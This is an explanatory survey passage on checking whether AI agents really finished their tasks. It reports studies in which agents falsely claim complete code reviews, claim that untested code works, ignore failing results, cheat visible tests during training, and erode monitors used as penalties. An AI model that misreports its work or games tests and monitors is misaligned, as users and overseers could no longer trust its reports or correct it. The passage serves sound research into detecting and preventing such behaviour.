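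Agents can start other agents, called subagents, and give them part of the reading. In a second experiment of 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the rest. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

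Subagents also complicate the check because coding tools store their activity in separate records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before measuring anything. An auditor who read only the main transcript could wrongly accuse an agent of inventing work that its subagents had done.

### Why reading a file does not prove review

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines were missing. Reading the relevant lines is therefore close to necessary for review.

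Telemetry can show that an agent skipped evidence it needed, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent found the defects in what it read, since agents still missed about one defect in six after receiving all the evidence. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read in full all four files containing planted defects but reported only two of the defects.

To study how this happens, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to approve or reject it. Runs that approved the proof often restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, so they in effect approved a corrected version. Some also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the models recognise a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of them. In longer reviews, an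 agent may also notice a defect but lose track of it before writing the report.

The touched-file measure is weaker still. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. An agent could raise its score by searching the whole collection for a common word, with no intention of reviewing anything. Counting lines would make that harder but would still measure only what reached the agent.

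An agent that skips files has not always done bad work either. A developer who asks for the most serious risks in a codebase may be happy with a targeted search, and an agent that explains it searched this way does not mislead anyone. When agents admitted a gap, they missed 76.8% of the planted defects, the highest rate of any group of runs, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. When agents falsely claimed complete coverage, they missed 58.2% and gave their users no reason to look again. The rate was 32.4% for runs in which the agent touched every file.

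Several limits affect how far OverclaimBench's rates apply. It covers five scenarios, and repeating them does not add variety. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model or its maker. The models may have recognised that they were being tested, despite the neutral prompts. To keep the scenarios out of training data, only vetted researchers can access them, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

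The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and agents may overclaim much less on short jobs. But the coverage check needs no planted defects, so a company could run it on real reviews if its transcripts keep the content of tool results. Claude Code's telemetry does not keep that content by default.

### Completion claims on longer projects

Checking whether an agent opened a file is easier than checking whether it finished a software project. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. They then compared the coding agents' final reports with the actions in the transcript, the files delivered, and the feedback the agents had received from test runs while they worked.

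| | Building a new agent | Improving an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

The agents' own records therefore contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted a shortfall. This suggests auditors with limited time should start with the reports that claim success. The numbers are small, however, and AI tools proposed the labels before the researchers reviewed them.

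In four of the six false reports about new agents, the model claimed that code worked although the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. A program could detect this by comparing the times of the last edit and the last test. In the other two reports, the model ignored unfavourable results. One round after an evaluator had scored both test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations, Qwen3.6 described a web-research agent as complete and validated.

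A report that matches the transcript may still describe a bad product. Wang, Qian and colleagues counted a report as false only if the records contradicted it, so failure on new cases was not enough by itself. The agents built in those 50 runs averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new cases, and 20 scored zero. Some coding agents had tested their work on the two examples they were given and could truthfully say that it passed. Comparing reports with transcripts detects overclaiming, but it can miss hollow completion when the agent's own tests are too narrow.

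In a third set of tasks, the coding agents had to add features to existing products. They delivered a patch in 33 runs, but 28 of those patches left some requested features missing, unused or incomplete. In 13 of the 33 runs, the product itself reported at least one outcome that its logs or stored data contradicted. One product reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, when it had applied no change and a file was still missing. People who use agents to build other agents may therefore have to check both the builder's report and the reports of what it built.

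### Testing the checkers with altered records

Before relying on an automated checker, a user needs to know how often it misses false claims and how often it rejects true ones. This is hard to measure with real transcripts because someone must first establish the truth about each run. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, altered records from real runs of a personal-assistant agent to make 637 pairs, each containing a version with one known fault and a matching control without it. The faults included a missing record of a required action and a response claiming an action the agent had never taken. Because the researchers made each change themselves, they knew the right answer without asking human annotators.

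They used the pairs to test their own checker, Sauron, against four existing ones. In Sauron, one model investigates the run and proposes claims, each citing the exact place in the record that supports it. A separate step retrieves the cited passage. If the claim is exact, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, a program compares the values. If it needs interpretation, another model call is given only the claim and the passage and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. Sauron can base a verdict only on claims that pass, unless it runs out of budget, in which case it marks the requirement as unmet.

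All the checkers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could see the agent's final response. Detection is the share of faulty versions a checker judged correctly, and false alarms are the share of controls it judged wrongly.

| Checker | Further evidence available | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, extended | Transcript | 84% | 13% |
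| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, extended | Final state and transcript | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and transcript | 78% | 42% |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 58% | 50% |

Autorubric did worse than chance when given only the agent's response, but much better with the full transcript. The test design explains part of this gap, because many of the inserted faults were visible only in the transcript. Access to the transcript was not enough by itself, since Agent-as-a-Judge had both kinds of evidence and still misjudged 42% of the controls.

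Sauron gave a clean verdict on 98% of sound records and 3% of faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 33. Gandalf with the transcript did so on 93% and 26%, a ratio below 4. These ratios apply to the faults that Sanayei and colleagues inserted, in runs by one agent doing one kind of work. The same researchers designed both the test and the winning checker.

Sauron did less well on errors that agents had made by themselves. In TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which other researchers had marked real mistakes, it located 73% of the marked errors in general-assistant tasks and 43% in programming tasks. It still beat both alternatives tested on TRAIL. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent could mislead Sauron by writing text to sway it, and say that they have not tested it against agents trained to exploit it. None of these checkers would be reliable if an agent could falsify the transcript.

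One group of faults showed a limit of even untampered transcripts. In these pairs, a tool reported a value that was missing from the faulty version's final state, as if the tool had failed to save it. Sauron, which compares the transcript with the state, judged every pair correctly. So did Archipelago, which had no access to the transcript and checked only what had changed. The extended versions of Autorubric and Gandalf had the full transcript but flagged the controls slightly more often than the faulty versions.

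## The case for checking the end state instead of the process

When a tool reports saving a value that it never saved, even a complete transcript will mislead its reader, and someone has to look at the stored data to find the error. This is one reason many developers judge agents by the state they leave behind and pay little attention to how they got there.

Users mostly want a result. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by telling the customer their flight is booked. The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database.

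Process rules can also fail sound work. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly found valid approaches the designers had not expected. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. In the bug-fix job, one agent might correct app/login.py while another corrects a shared function that checks passwords throughout the application. A rule that app/login.py must change would fail the second agent, even though its fix might be better.

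Rigid checks of the result can also reject correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the benchmark and used a less restrictive harness. An end-state check therefore has to accept every correct result, including those its designer did not anticipate.

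A correct result also doesn't show how the agent obtained it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that agents complete by breaking the rules.

### Confident reports of changes that never happened

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani calls a run a false success when the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated their reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

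Besides the AppWorld runs, Advani studied 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. False success made up 45% to 48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That check may explain the low rate, but telecom was the only setting with such a check and may differ from the others in other ways.

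Advani also tested whether LLM judges could recognise false successes from the transcripts. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. None of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion.

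A simple classifier that learned word patterns from labelled runs scored about 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models. The best checker that Sanayei and colleagues tested did much better with a newer model and access to the final state. Advani's labels for τ²-Bench also came partly from searching closing messages for certain phrases, although people agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels. But a better judge of transcripts would still have to infer whether the database had changed. For high-stakes uses, Advani suggests checking the agent's account directly against the environment.

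Even a crude check could catch many false reports. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined ten models that controlled agents in simulated physical environments. Depending on the model, the agent had made no progress towards the goal in 65% to 88% of false success reports.

### Stating what must be true afterwards

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the world after an action or task. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write it as a function C. It takes the state after the action, S′, and returns 1 only if every intended effect is present. For an agent that records an invoice, the function is

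C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is correct] ∧ [its amount is correct]

where ∧ means "and". A check that only looked for the row would pass a half-finished entry with the wrong amount.

For the bug-fix job, a developer might write four postconditions:

- The application refuses a login with an empty password.
- It still accepts a login with the correct password.
- The existing tests pass on a fresh copy of the code.
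- The branch that the developer named contains the fix.

The second condition is necessary because an agent that broke the login page altogether would satisfy the first. The fourth would have caught the agent described earlier that pushed its work to the wrong repository. A system can't work out such conditions from a tool call alone, so someone who understands the task has to supply them.

It is easy to write a check that is too weak. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj describe "vacuous" checks, which pass when the thing they should inspect is missing. They found 47 in their own catalogue of agent workflows, in code they had already reviewed and released. One check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it never examined citations to law reports outside its own reference list.

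After being repaired, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but those results contained faults that had already guided the repairs. The checks accepted 23.3% of results with new kinds of damage. Even if checks with that error rate passed every sound result, they would be only about 4.3 times as likely to pass a sound result as a damaged one (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.233). The damage was artificial, so the ratio for agents' real mistakes could be higher or lower.

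Postconditions also tend to describe the requested change and omit what should have stayed the same. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer.

Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. On unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. A developer could catch many unwanted changes by comparing the whole state before and after the run, then checking the differences against a list of permitted changes. In the bug-fix job, this would reveal every file the agent had left altered, but not a change it had made and then reversed.

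### When agents check and still report wrongly

A read-back is a query to the affected system that checks whether an action had its intended effect. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a method that requires a read-back after every successful change, because a tool's success message alone does not update the agent's record of the world. In the bug-fix job, the agent would push its work, then fetch the branch from the server and confirm that the new commit was there.

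A false success message can cause further failures. In an experiment on AppWorld, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) independently varied whether a database change had happened and whether the agent's history recorded it as successful. When the change was missing, agents completed 28.5% of tasks if the history recorded success and 45.4% if it recorded failure. This difference is consistent with agents often trusting the message instead of checking.

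But agents can also misread or ignore what they check. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski studied this in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, the source of the 56 deadline trials described earlier. Their agents used a live data service that joins independently run storage sites, and changes take time to spread between the sites. In the main task, an agent had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds.

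Before each run, an operator set a contract that specified the condition to check, the start time and deadline, who was responsible, and what to do after a failure. A separate program then read the state of the target site every three seconds, without showing the agent the results. The agent met the contract if the file's size at the target matched the expected size by the deadline.

Before making the 21 false reports in normal service, agents had checked the following:

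| What the agent had checked | False reports |
|---|---|
| The target, which held nothing | 6 |
| The transfer job, which the service had accepted although no data had arrived | 5 |
| A copy that did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the parent folder, which it mistook for the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

An auditor who gave credit for any read-back would have accepted 20 of these 21 reports. Six agents had the right evidence and contradicted it, while nine relied on something that did not show whether the file had arrived. The five late copies are less serious, since a user with no deadline would have received what they wanted. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, and elsewhere counts only four late arrivals.)

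Clearer instructions helped the agents do the work but did not make their reports reliable. When the researchers told agents the exact target, condition and deadline, missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8 in 56 trials. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

In further trials, Orzechowski and colleagues used the separate program as a completion gate, which blocks a report until the required condition holds. After a failure, the system waited, checked again or sent the agent back to retry, depending on the apparent cause. The researchers also tested a fault that delayed transfers by 35 seconds, which made the deadline impossible to meet.

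| Condition | False reports without the gate | Reports admitted by the gate | Admitted reports later contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 21 of 56 trials | 56 of 56 trials | 0 |
| Delayed transfers | 37 of 56 trials | 53 of 56 trials | 0 |

The table counts false reports differently with and without the gate. Without the gate, a report was false if the copy had missed its deadline, but with the gate, an admitted report was false only if later readings contradicted it. All 53 admitted copies in the delayed condition were late, although the system kept a record of the missed deadline. The gate and the later readings also used the same test of file size, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed both. The gate increased model costs by 5% to 17% for the two models with separate bills.

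The accuracy of any end-state check depends on when it reads the state. In a file-copying task, a single reading taken when the agent reported was nearly as accurate as repeated readings, with one error in 56 trials. But when the task was to delete a file from every site, a single reading wrongly accepted nine of 16 failures. A reading can also come too early and miss an effect that hasn't appeared yet. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let their checker return "unknown", so that the system waits instead of repeating an action that may have worked.

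Repeated readings cannot catch an effect that appears after they stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a tool call may schedule a later action that the tool's interface doesn't reveal. In the bug-fix job, the new code might pass every check in the afternoon and fail in the overnight application build.

### Effect receipts and completion gates

An effect receipt records what an action actually changed. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes something weaker, a signed record of a tool call. That record can expose an agent that claims a tool returned five results when it returned three, but it cannot show that the tool's answer was true.

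Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, combine effect receipts with a completion gate. Before the agent starts, their system turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions and obligations. After each action that changes something, it issues a receipt only if four conditions hold:

- The tool and its inputs match what the system authorised.
- The call succeeded.
- The postconditions hold.
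- The evidence for important inputs, such as a payment's recipient, is still valid.

Each receipt closes one obligation. The gate accepts the final report only when every required obligation is verified or the contract allows an exemption. The obligations in the bug-fix job might be to change the code, pass the tests and push the fix. The receipt for the push would identify the commit now on the server. If the push failed, the gate would block the report even if the code was correct.

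Liao and colleagues tested each component with 126 cases built from 21 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking work. In 63 cases an action went wrong, for example because the tool failed or received inputs that had not been authorised. In another 24, the agent claimed success too early or with only part of the work done. The remaining 39 covered normal completion and legitimate recovery.

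| Version of the system | Faulty actions detected | Rate of accepting false completions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 0% |
| Without effect receipts | 0% | 58.2% |
| Without the final gate | 100% | 100% |

These results are extreme partly because the test removes the only component that looks for a fault. They still show that detecting a failed action is not enough if the agent can report success anyway.

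A separate test on ordinary tasks better shows the value of receipts. Agents completed 80.7% of tasks with the full system and 68.4% without receipt-based completion. They completed 85.3% with no security controls at all, so the system as a whole lowered the completion rate. Even with every component in place, agents made false completion claims at a rate of 9.8%, and the gate then had to check these claims.

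A receipt can also accurately record the wrong action. In one simulated attack, the attacker altered a bill that the agent was supposed to pay. The agent sent money to the wrong account, and the receipt correctly showed that the payment matched the authorised details.

Writing obligations for every task takes work, so some gates rely on a second model instead. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that use desktop software. The second model receives the user's instruction and inspects the saved files and application data, but never sees the agent's account of its work. It caught a calendar import that had saved only 8 of 14 events.

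The same gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mainly because they contained wrong values it could not calculate independently. That figure excludes work the agent fully corrected after a rejection. Still, a pass from this gate is much better evidence that the output exists and is in the right place than that its contents are correct.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. Asking agents to recheck their own work before finishing changed average accuracy by −0.5 to +6.2 percentage points on two coding benchmarks. Designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised costs by 48% to 76%. A separate critic model, which could run tests but not change the work, raised average accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 points and costs by no more than 25%.

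Checking can damage the end state. In one run, an agent that was asked to recheck its work pushed test content to live branches and failed the task because it left the content there. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) requires a read-only verifier because a verifier's approval is no longer independent if it repairs the work.

Zhang and colleagues compared critics that saw only the task and the agent's changes with critics that also saw the full record of the run. The full record helped on one coding benchmark, made no consistent difference on the other and gave worse results on visual tasks. It made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reviewer often doesn't need to see the process, although it concerns improving the work rather than proving it complete.

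### Work that leaves little to check

An end-state check needs a state that someone can read and a standard for judging it. Research reports often have no clear standard to be judged against. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and that the correct answer can change when the sources change. Yang, Jian and colleagues say that inspecting program data offers no advantage for image editing and page layout, because the user cares about what appears on the screen.

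Reviews are particularly difficult to check by their end state. An agent that audits a codebase may change nothing except its report, and a report that lists no faults looks the same whether the agent read every file or only one. Someone could test the review by planting defects or repeating it, but a transcript showing which files the agent opened is evidence that takes less work to get.

In other cases the state exists but the checker cannot reach it, for example because it is inside another company's system. The rubric in *Verify by Doing* (2026) does not count missing access as proof of failure, or a successful tool response as proof that every requested effect occurred.

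## The sceptical case that signals fail once they are optimised against

People trust system-level records, transcripts and end-state checks because these signals agreed with the truth when compared on past runs. Sceptics accept those measurements but doubt that the agreement will last. They argue that once developers train or choose agents by a signal, runs that leave the work unfinished will come to show it as often as runs that complete it.

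The argument applies Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pursuing a stand-in for a goal so hard that the stand-in no longer tracks the goal.

Suppose a developer notices that agents in the bug-fix job that run the tests after their last edit have usually fixed the bug. Those agents ran the tests to find out whether the fix worked. If the developer starts rewarding agents for running tests, some will run them and ignore the results. The log entries will look the same as before, but they will be much weaker evidence that the bug is gone.

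### Selection without intent

Deliberate evasion requires an agent that knows about a monitor and acts to mislead it. Selection by training needs neither the knowledge nor the aim. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with others at the same task:

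advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage is calculated only from scores, so how an attempt reached its score has no effect.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard bug. One fixes the bug and shows the signal, two happen to show the signal without fixing the bug, and five do neither. If the signal alone earns one point, the group's mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. All three attempts that showed the signal get the same advantage, about +1.3. Training therefore reinforces two failed attempts for each genuine fix, although none of the eight involved a plan to deceive.

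On easier tasks, the same reward could help. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, nearly all the runs that showed the signal were genuine, so rewarding it would mostly reinforce real work. The reward is most dangerous when the work is hard and the signal is easy to produce.

A company that tries several models or prompts and keeps whichever has the best dashboard figures applies the same kind of pressure as training, though more weakly. Looking for deceptive plans in an agent's reasoning would not detect this selection, because there may be no such plans.

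### What happened to system-call monitoring

Security researchers argued over a similar problem long before language models could use tools. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions from the order of a program's system calls. They recorded a program during normal use and listed which calls followed which, and how many steps apart. Unfamiliar pairs in a new run might mean that an intruder had taken over the program.

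Their example uses this normal sequence, with a distance of up to three steps:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

If a new run has "open" in place of the fourth call, four of its pairs are missing from the list. A sequence of eight calls has 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%.

The method worked well on real programs because they were repetitive. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls, but the list of normal pairs had only about 1,500 entries. Other common programs, checked against sendmail's list, had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32%. Forrest and colleagues ignored the calls' arguments, such as the name of the file to open, to see how well a simple model could work.

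Later work showed that attackers could make harmful activity resemble a program's normal sequences of system calls. In *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues responded with a system that learned what each call's arguments normally looked like, including their length and structure, and judged every call separately. They expected this to resist imitation better because a harmful action usually has to name something unusual, such as a program that a mail server never starts, and that name remains unusual even when the surrounding calls are normal.

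On a standard test set from 1999, the argument model detected all 25 attacks with 39 false alarms. A sequence model missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. These were ordinary attacks, so the comparison shows that the argument model was more accurate but doesn't test whether it resists imitation. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might imitate normal arguments too. They suggested using both models, so that an attack would have to pass as normal under each.

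Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, argued that efforts to make monitors harder to evade had made them worse in other ways. Models that tracked more detail needed more training data and raised more false alarms. Models derived from a program's code avoided false alarms but missed attacks that misused the program's legitimate functions. Somayaji had helped develop the original method, so he was partly defending his own work.

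Their more general point is that a practical monitor sees only a few features of what a program does. It has to treat all states that share those features as the same, and some of the states it accepts will be unsafe. If safe is the set of truly safe states and safe′ is the collection of groups that the monitor accepts, then

|⋃safe′ − safe| > 0

At least one accepted state is unsafe. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a log records only file names and exit codes, two runs that match on both will look identical in it, even if only one of them did the work.

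A later paper by the same two researchers, in the NYS Cyber Security Conference's *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Symposium on Information Assurance* (2007), compared a strict model with a looser one on 12 days of records from a server that looks up internet addresses. The strict model, which accepted only complete six-call sequences in its training data, raised 106 false alarms, while the looser model, based on pairs of calls, raised three. But the looser model would have accepted about 9.4 million different sequences, compared with 958 for the strict one, giving an attacker far more ways to imitate normal behaviour.

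This trade-off is probably harsher for coding agents. Sendmail does much the same thing every day, while an agent may write and run a new script for each job, so a strict model of the agent's normal behaviour would raise many more alarms. But the history doesn't show how training the agent would affect such a model, since the imitations came from people who set out to defeat it.

### Tool calls whose results the agent doesn't use

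Ma and colleagues studied research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources. Developers often train these agents with a reward of the form

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

where R_format scores whether the agent's messages and tool calls are well formed, R_answer scores the final answer, and λ sets the balance. Neither part measures whether the agent used what its tools returned. An agent that already remembers the answer, or guesses it, can earn full marks with searches that contribute nothing. Ma and colleagues call this "tool-call hacking".

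DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, was retrained with a larger set of tools. In tests, web searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and only 3.2% used the browser that opens the pages found. The agent would look very active to an auditor who counted searches. The uneven split does not prove the research was superficial, because a search result includes a short extract that may be enough to answer the question.

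A more direct test is to replace a tool's result and check whether the agent's reasoning changes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a result with the single word "content", DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. They show one example and say the pattern was consistent, but don't report how often it occurred.

The proposed remedy, Proof-of-Use, builds this kind of test into training. After each tool result, the agent has to state whether it was helpful and cite the passages it used. When the agent says yes, the training program swaps the cited passages for irrelevant text and measures the agent's confidence that the result was helpful, both before the swap (q) and after it (q′). The reward is q − q′, so if confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6, and if confidence doesn't change, the reward is zero. Further rewards depend on valid citations and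 on whether the cited evidence supports the answer.

With the same tools, the Proof-of-Use agent scored 67.2% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On a similar set, it scored 78.0% against 67.4%. When an irrelevant tool was added to a test on biomedical questions, the Proof-of-Use agent's score fell by 1.7 points and the original DeepResearcher's by 7.1. These results show that the Proof-of-Use agent gave better answers, but they don't measure how often the agents ignored their evidence.

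Ma and colleagues limit their claim to retrieval tools, because the effects of running code are easier to observe. But the AgentSWE experiments showed that a coding agent can also ignore what it observes.

### Which detectors survived as training penalties

*Proof-of-Use* does not measure a signal before and after training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report such measurements in *HACKTRACE* for detectors of cheating in code. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with visible tests, and kept a separate set of tests hidden. They told the model that printing the expected outputs for the examples would count as success. Without that permission, it cheated in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs, so the rates below describe an artificial situation.

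The training reward was

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is a detector's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With no penalty, about 85% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Jiang and colleagues then tried several detectors with λ set to 10. The table covers the middle stage of training, steps 140 to 240. AUROC here measures how well a detector separated cheats from honest solutions among those produced in training.

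| Detector used as the penalty | Cheats among passing solutions | Attempts that passed honestly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace, which reads the model's internal activity | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |
| Classifier using 22 features of the finished code | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| Classifier using 7 of those features | 4.7% | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| Classifier using word patterns | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |

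The word-pattern classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.14. It would have been useless at 0.5, but at 0.14 it was misleading, because it usually rated cheats as more honest than honest work. The exact figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.08 to 0.78) because most of the remaining cheats came from a few training runs. Still, this is a clear example of the decay that sceptics predict. It also casts doubt on the simple classifier that outperformed LLM judges in Advani's study of false success, which relied on word patterns too.

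The other detectors show that decay isn't inevitable, at least over this much training. HackTrace still had an AUROC of 0.98 in the last stage, up to step 360. It also stayed accurate with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, although only over 120 steps. Jiang and colleagues designed HackTrace and included the 22-feature classifier as a comparison, so the classifier's result may be more persuasive.

An accurate signal doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 and some visible tests that no honest solution could pass, HackTrace gave cheats an average suspicion score of 0.88. Cheats therefore received an average reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while honest failures received about −0.08. In continued training, cheats came to make up 94.8% of passing solutions, even though the detector separated them from honest solutions almost perfectly. The penalty was too small, but someone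 who looked only at the cheating rate might have wrongly blamed the detector.

Another penalty eliminated cheating, but the model also stopped doing most of the work. The penalty was based on a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity while it answered a question about its own honesty. The probe gave honest solutions fairly high suspicion scores, so the penalty for passing honestly could exceed the reward. At the final check, at step 360, the model submitted an empty file in 90% of attempts, passed honestly in 2.2%, and cheated in none. This collapse did not occur when Jiang and colleagues refitted the probe with more complete labels.

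### Probes and judges as penalties

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied cheating that emerged without any instructions permitting it. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings:

- In programming, the model could interfere with the tests that scored it.
- In medical conversations, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
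- In short biographies, it could earn more for added detail than it lost for inventing facts.

They repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in a different order.

On programming tasks, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. When Wong and colleagues penalised attempts flagged by a probe or an LLM judge, most runs still ended in cheating. The model's real ability finished slightly above its starting point with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Both results were far below the level it reached when they removed the loophole.

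One study compared real monitors with artificial ones that were given the correct answer but reported the wrong one at random in a fixed share of cases. Artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Training can reinforce behaviour that fits the patterns in a real monitor's mistakes, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

Some arithmetic shows why random mistakes do less damage. An attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earns on average

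3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty is the better strategy for the agent while the monitor stays 90% accurate, but cheating becomes better if accuracy falls below about 83%. A monitor that appears accurate enough before training can fall below that threshold during training, because the attempts it misjudges become more common.

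Wong and colleagues tested several changes in the programming setting:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A more capable judge | Less cheating, and 19.4% of problems solved after training instead of 12.7% |
| Stronger or more frequent penalties | Less cheating, but 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers at one extreme setting |
| Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them | With probes, the model's internal activity did not shift to avoid detection, but some cheating remained. With judges, no benefit |
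| Easier problems | 60% of unmonitored runs cheated instead of 100% |
| A probe trained on cheating from earlier runs | No cheating when the same runs were repeated. In new runs, little cheating, but the model's internal activity shifted |

The result for easier problems fits the example of the eight attempts, because training reinforces honest work more often when that work succeeds more often.

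Combining several of these changes helped in the other two settings. In medical conversations, the improved probe and judge each cut the rate of undue agreement by more than 22 points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, the improved judge cut invention by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance. They tested one small model that did not reason in text before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

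### The same score from honest and dishonest runs

In an ordinary deployment, nobody has the true labels that these researchers used, so an operator who sees a monitor's score fall has to decide without them whether behaviour has improved. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) tested whether a low score supports that conclusion.

Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems, each with one visible test and a small set of hidden ones. Their monitor estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since the main shortcut was available from the start. One version measured this at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single point. Before training, both separated cheating from honest work moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. They trained three runs with each version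 and tested 128 solutions from every run.

| Training run | Median monitor score | Passed the visible test but failed a hidden one | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Five points, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
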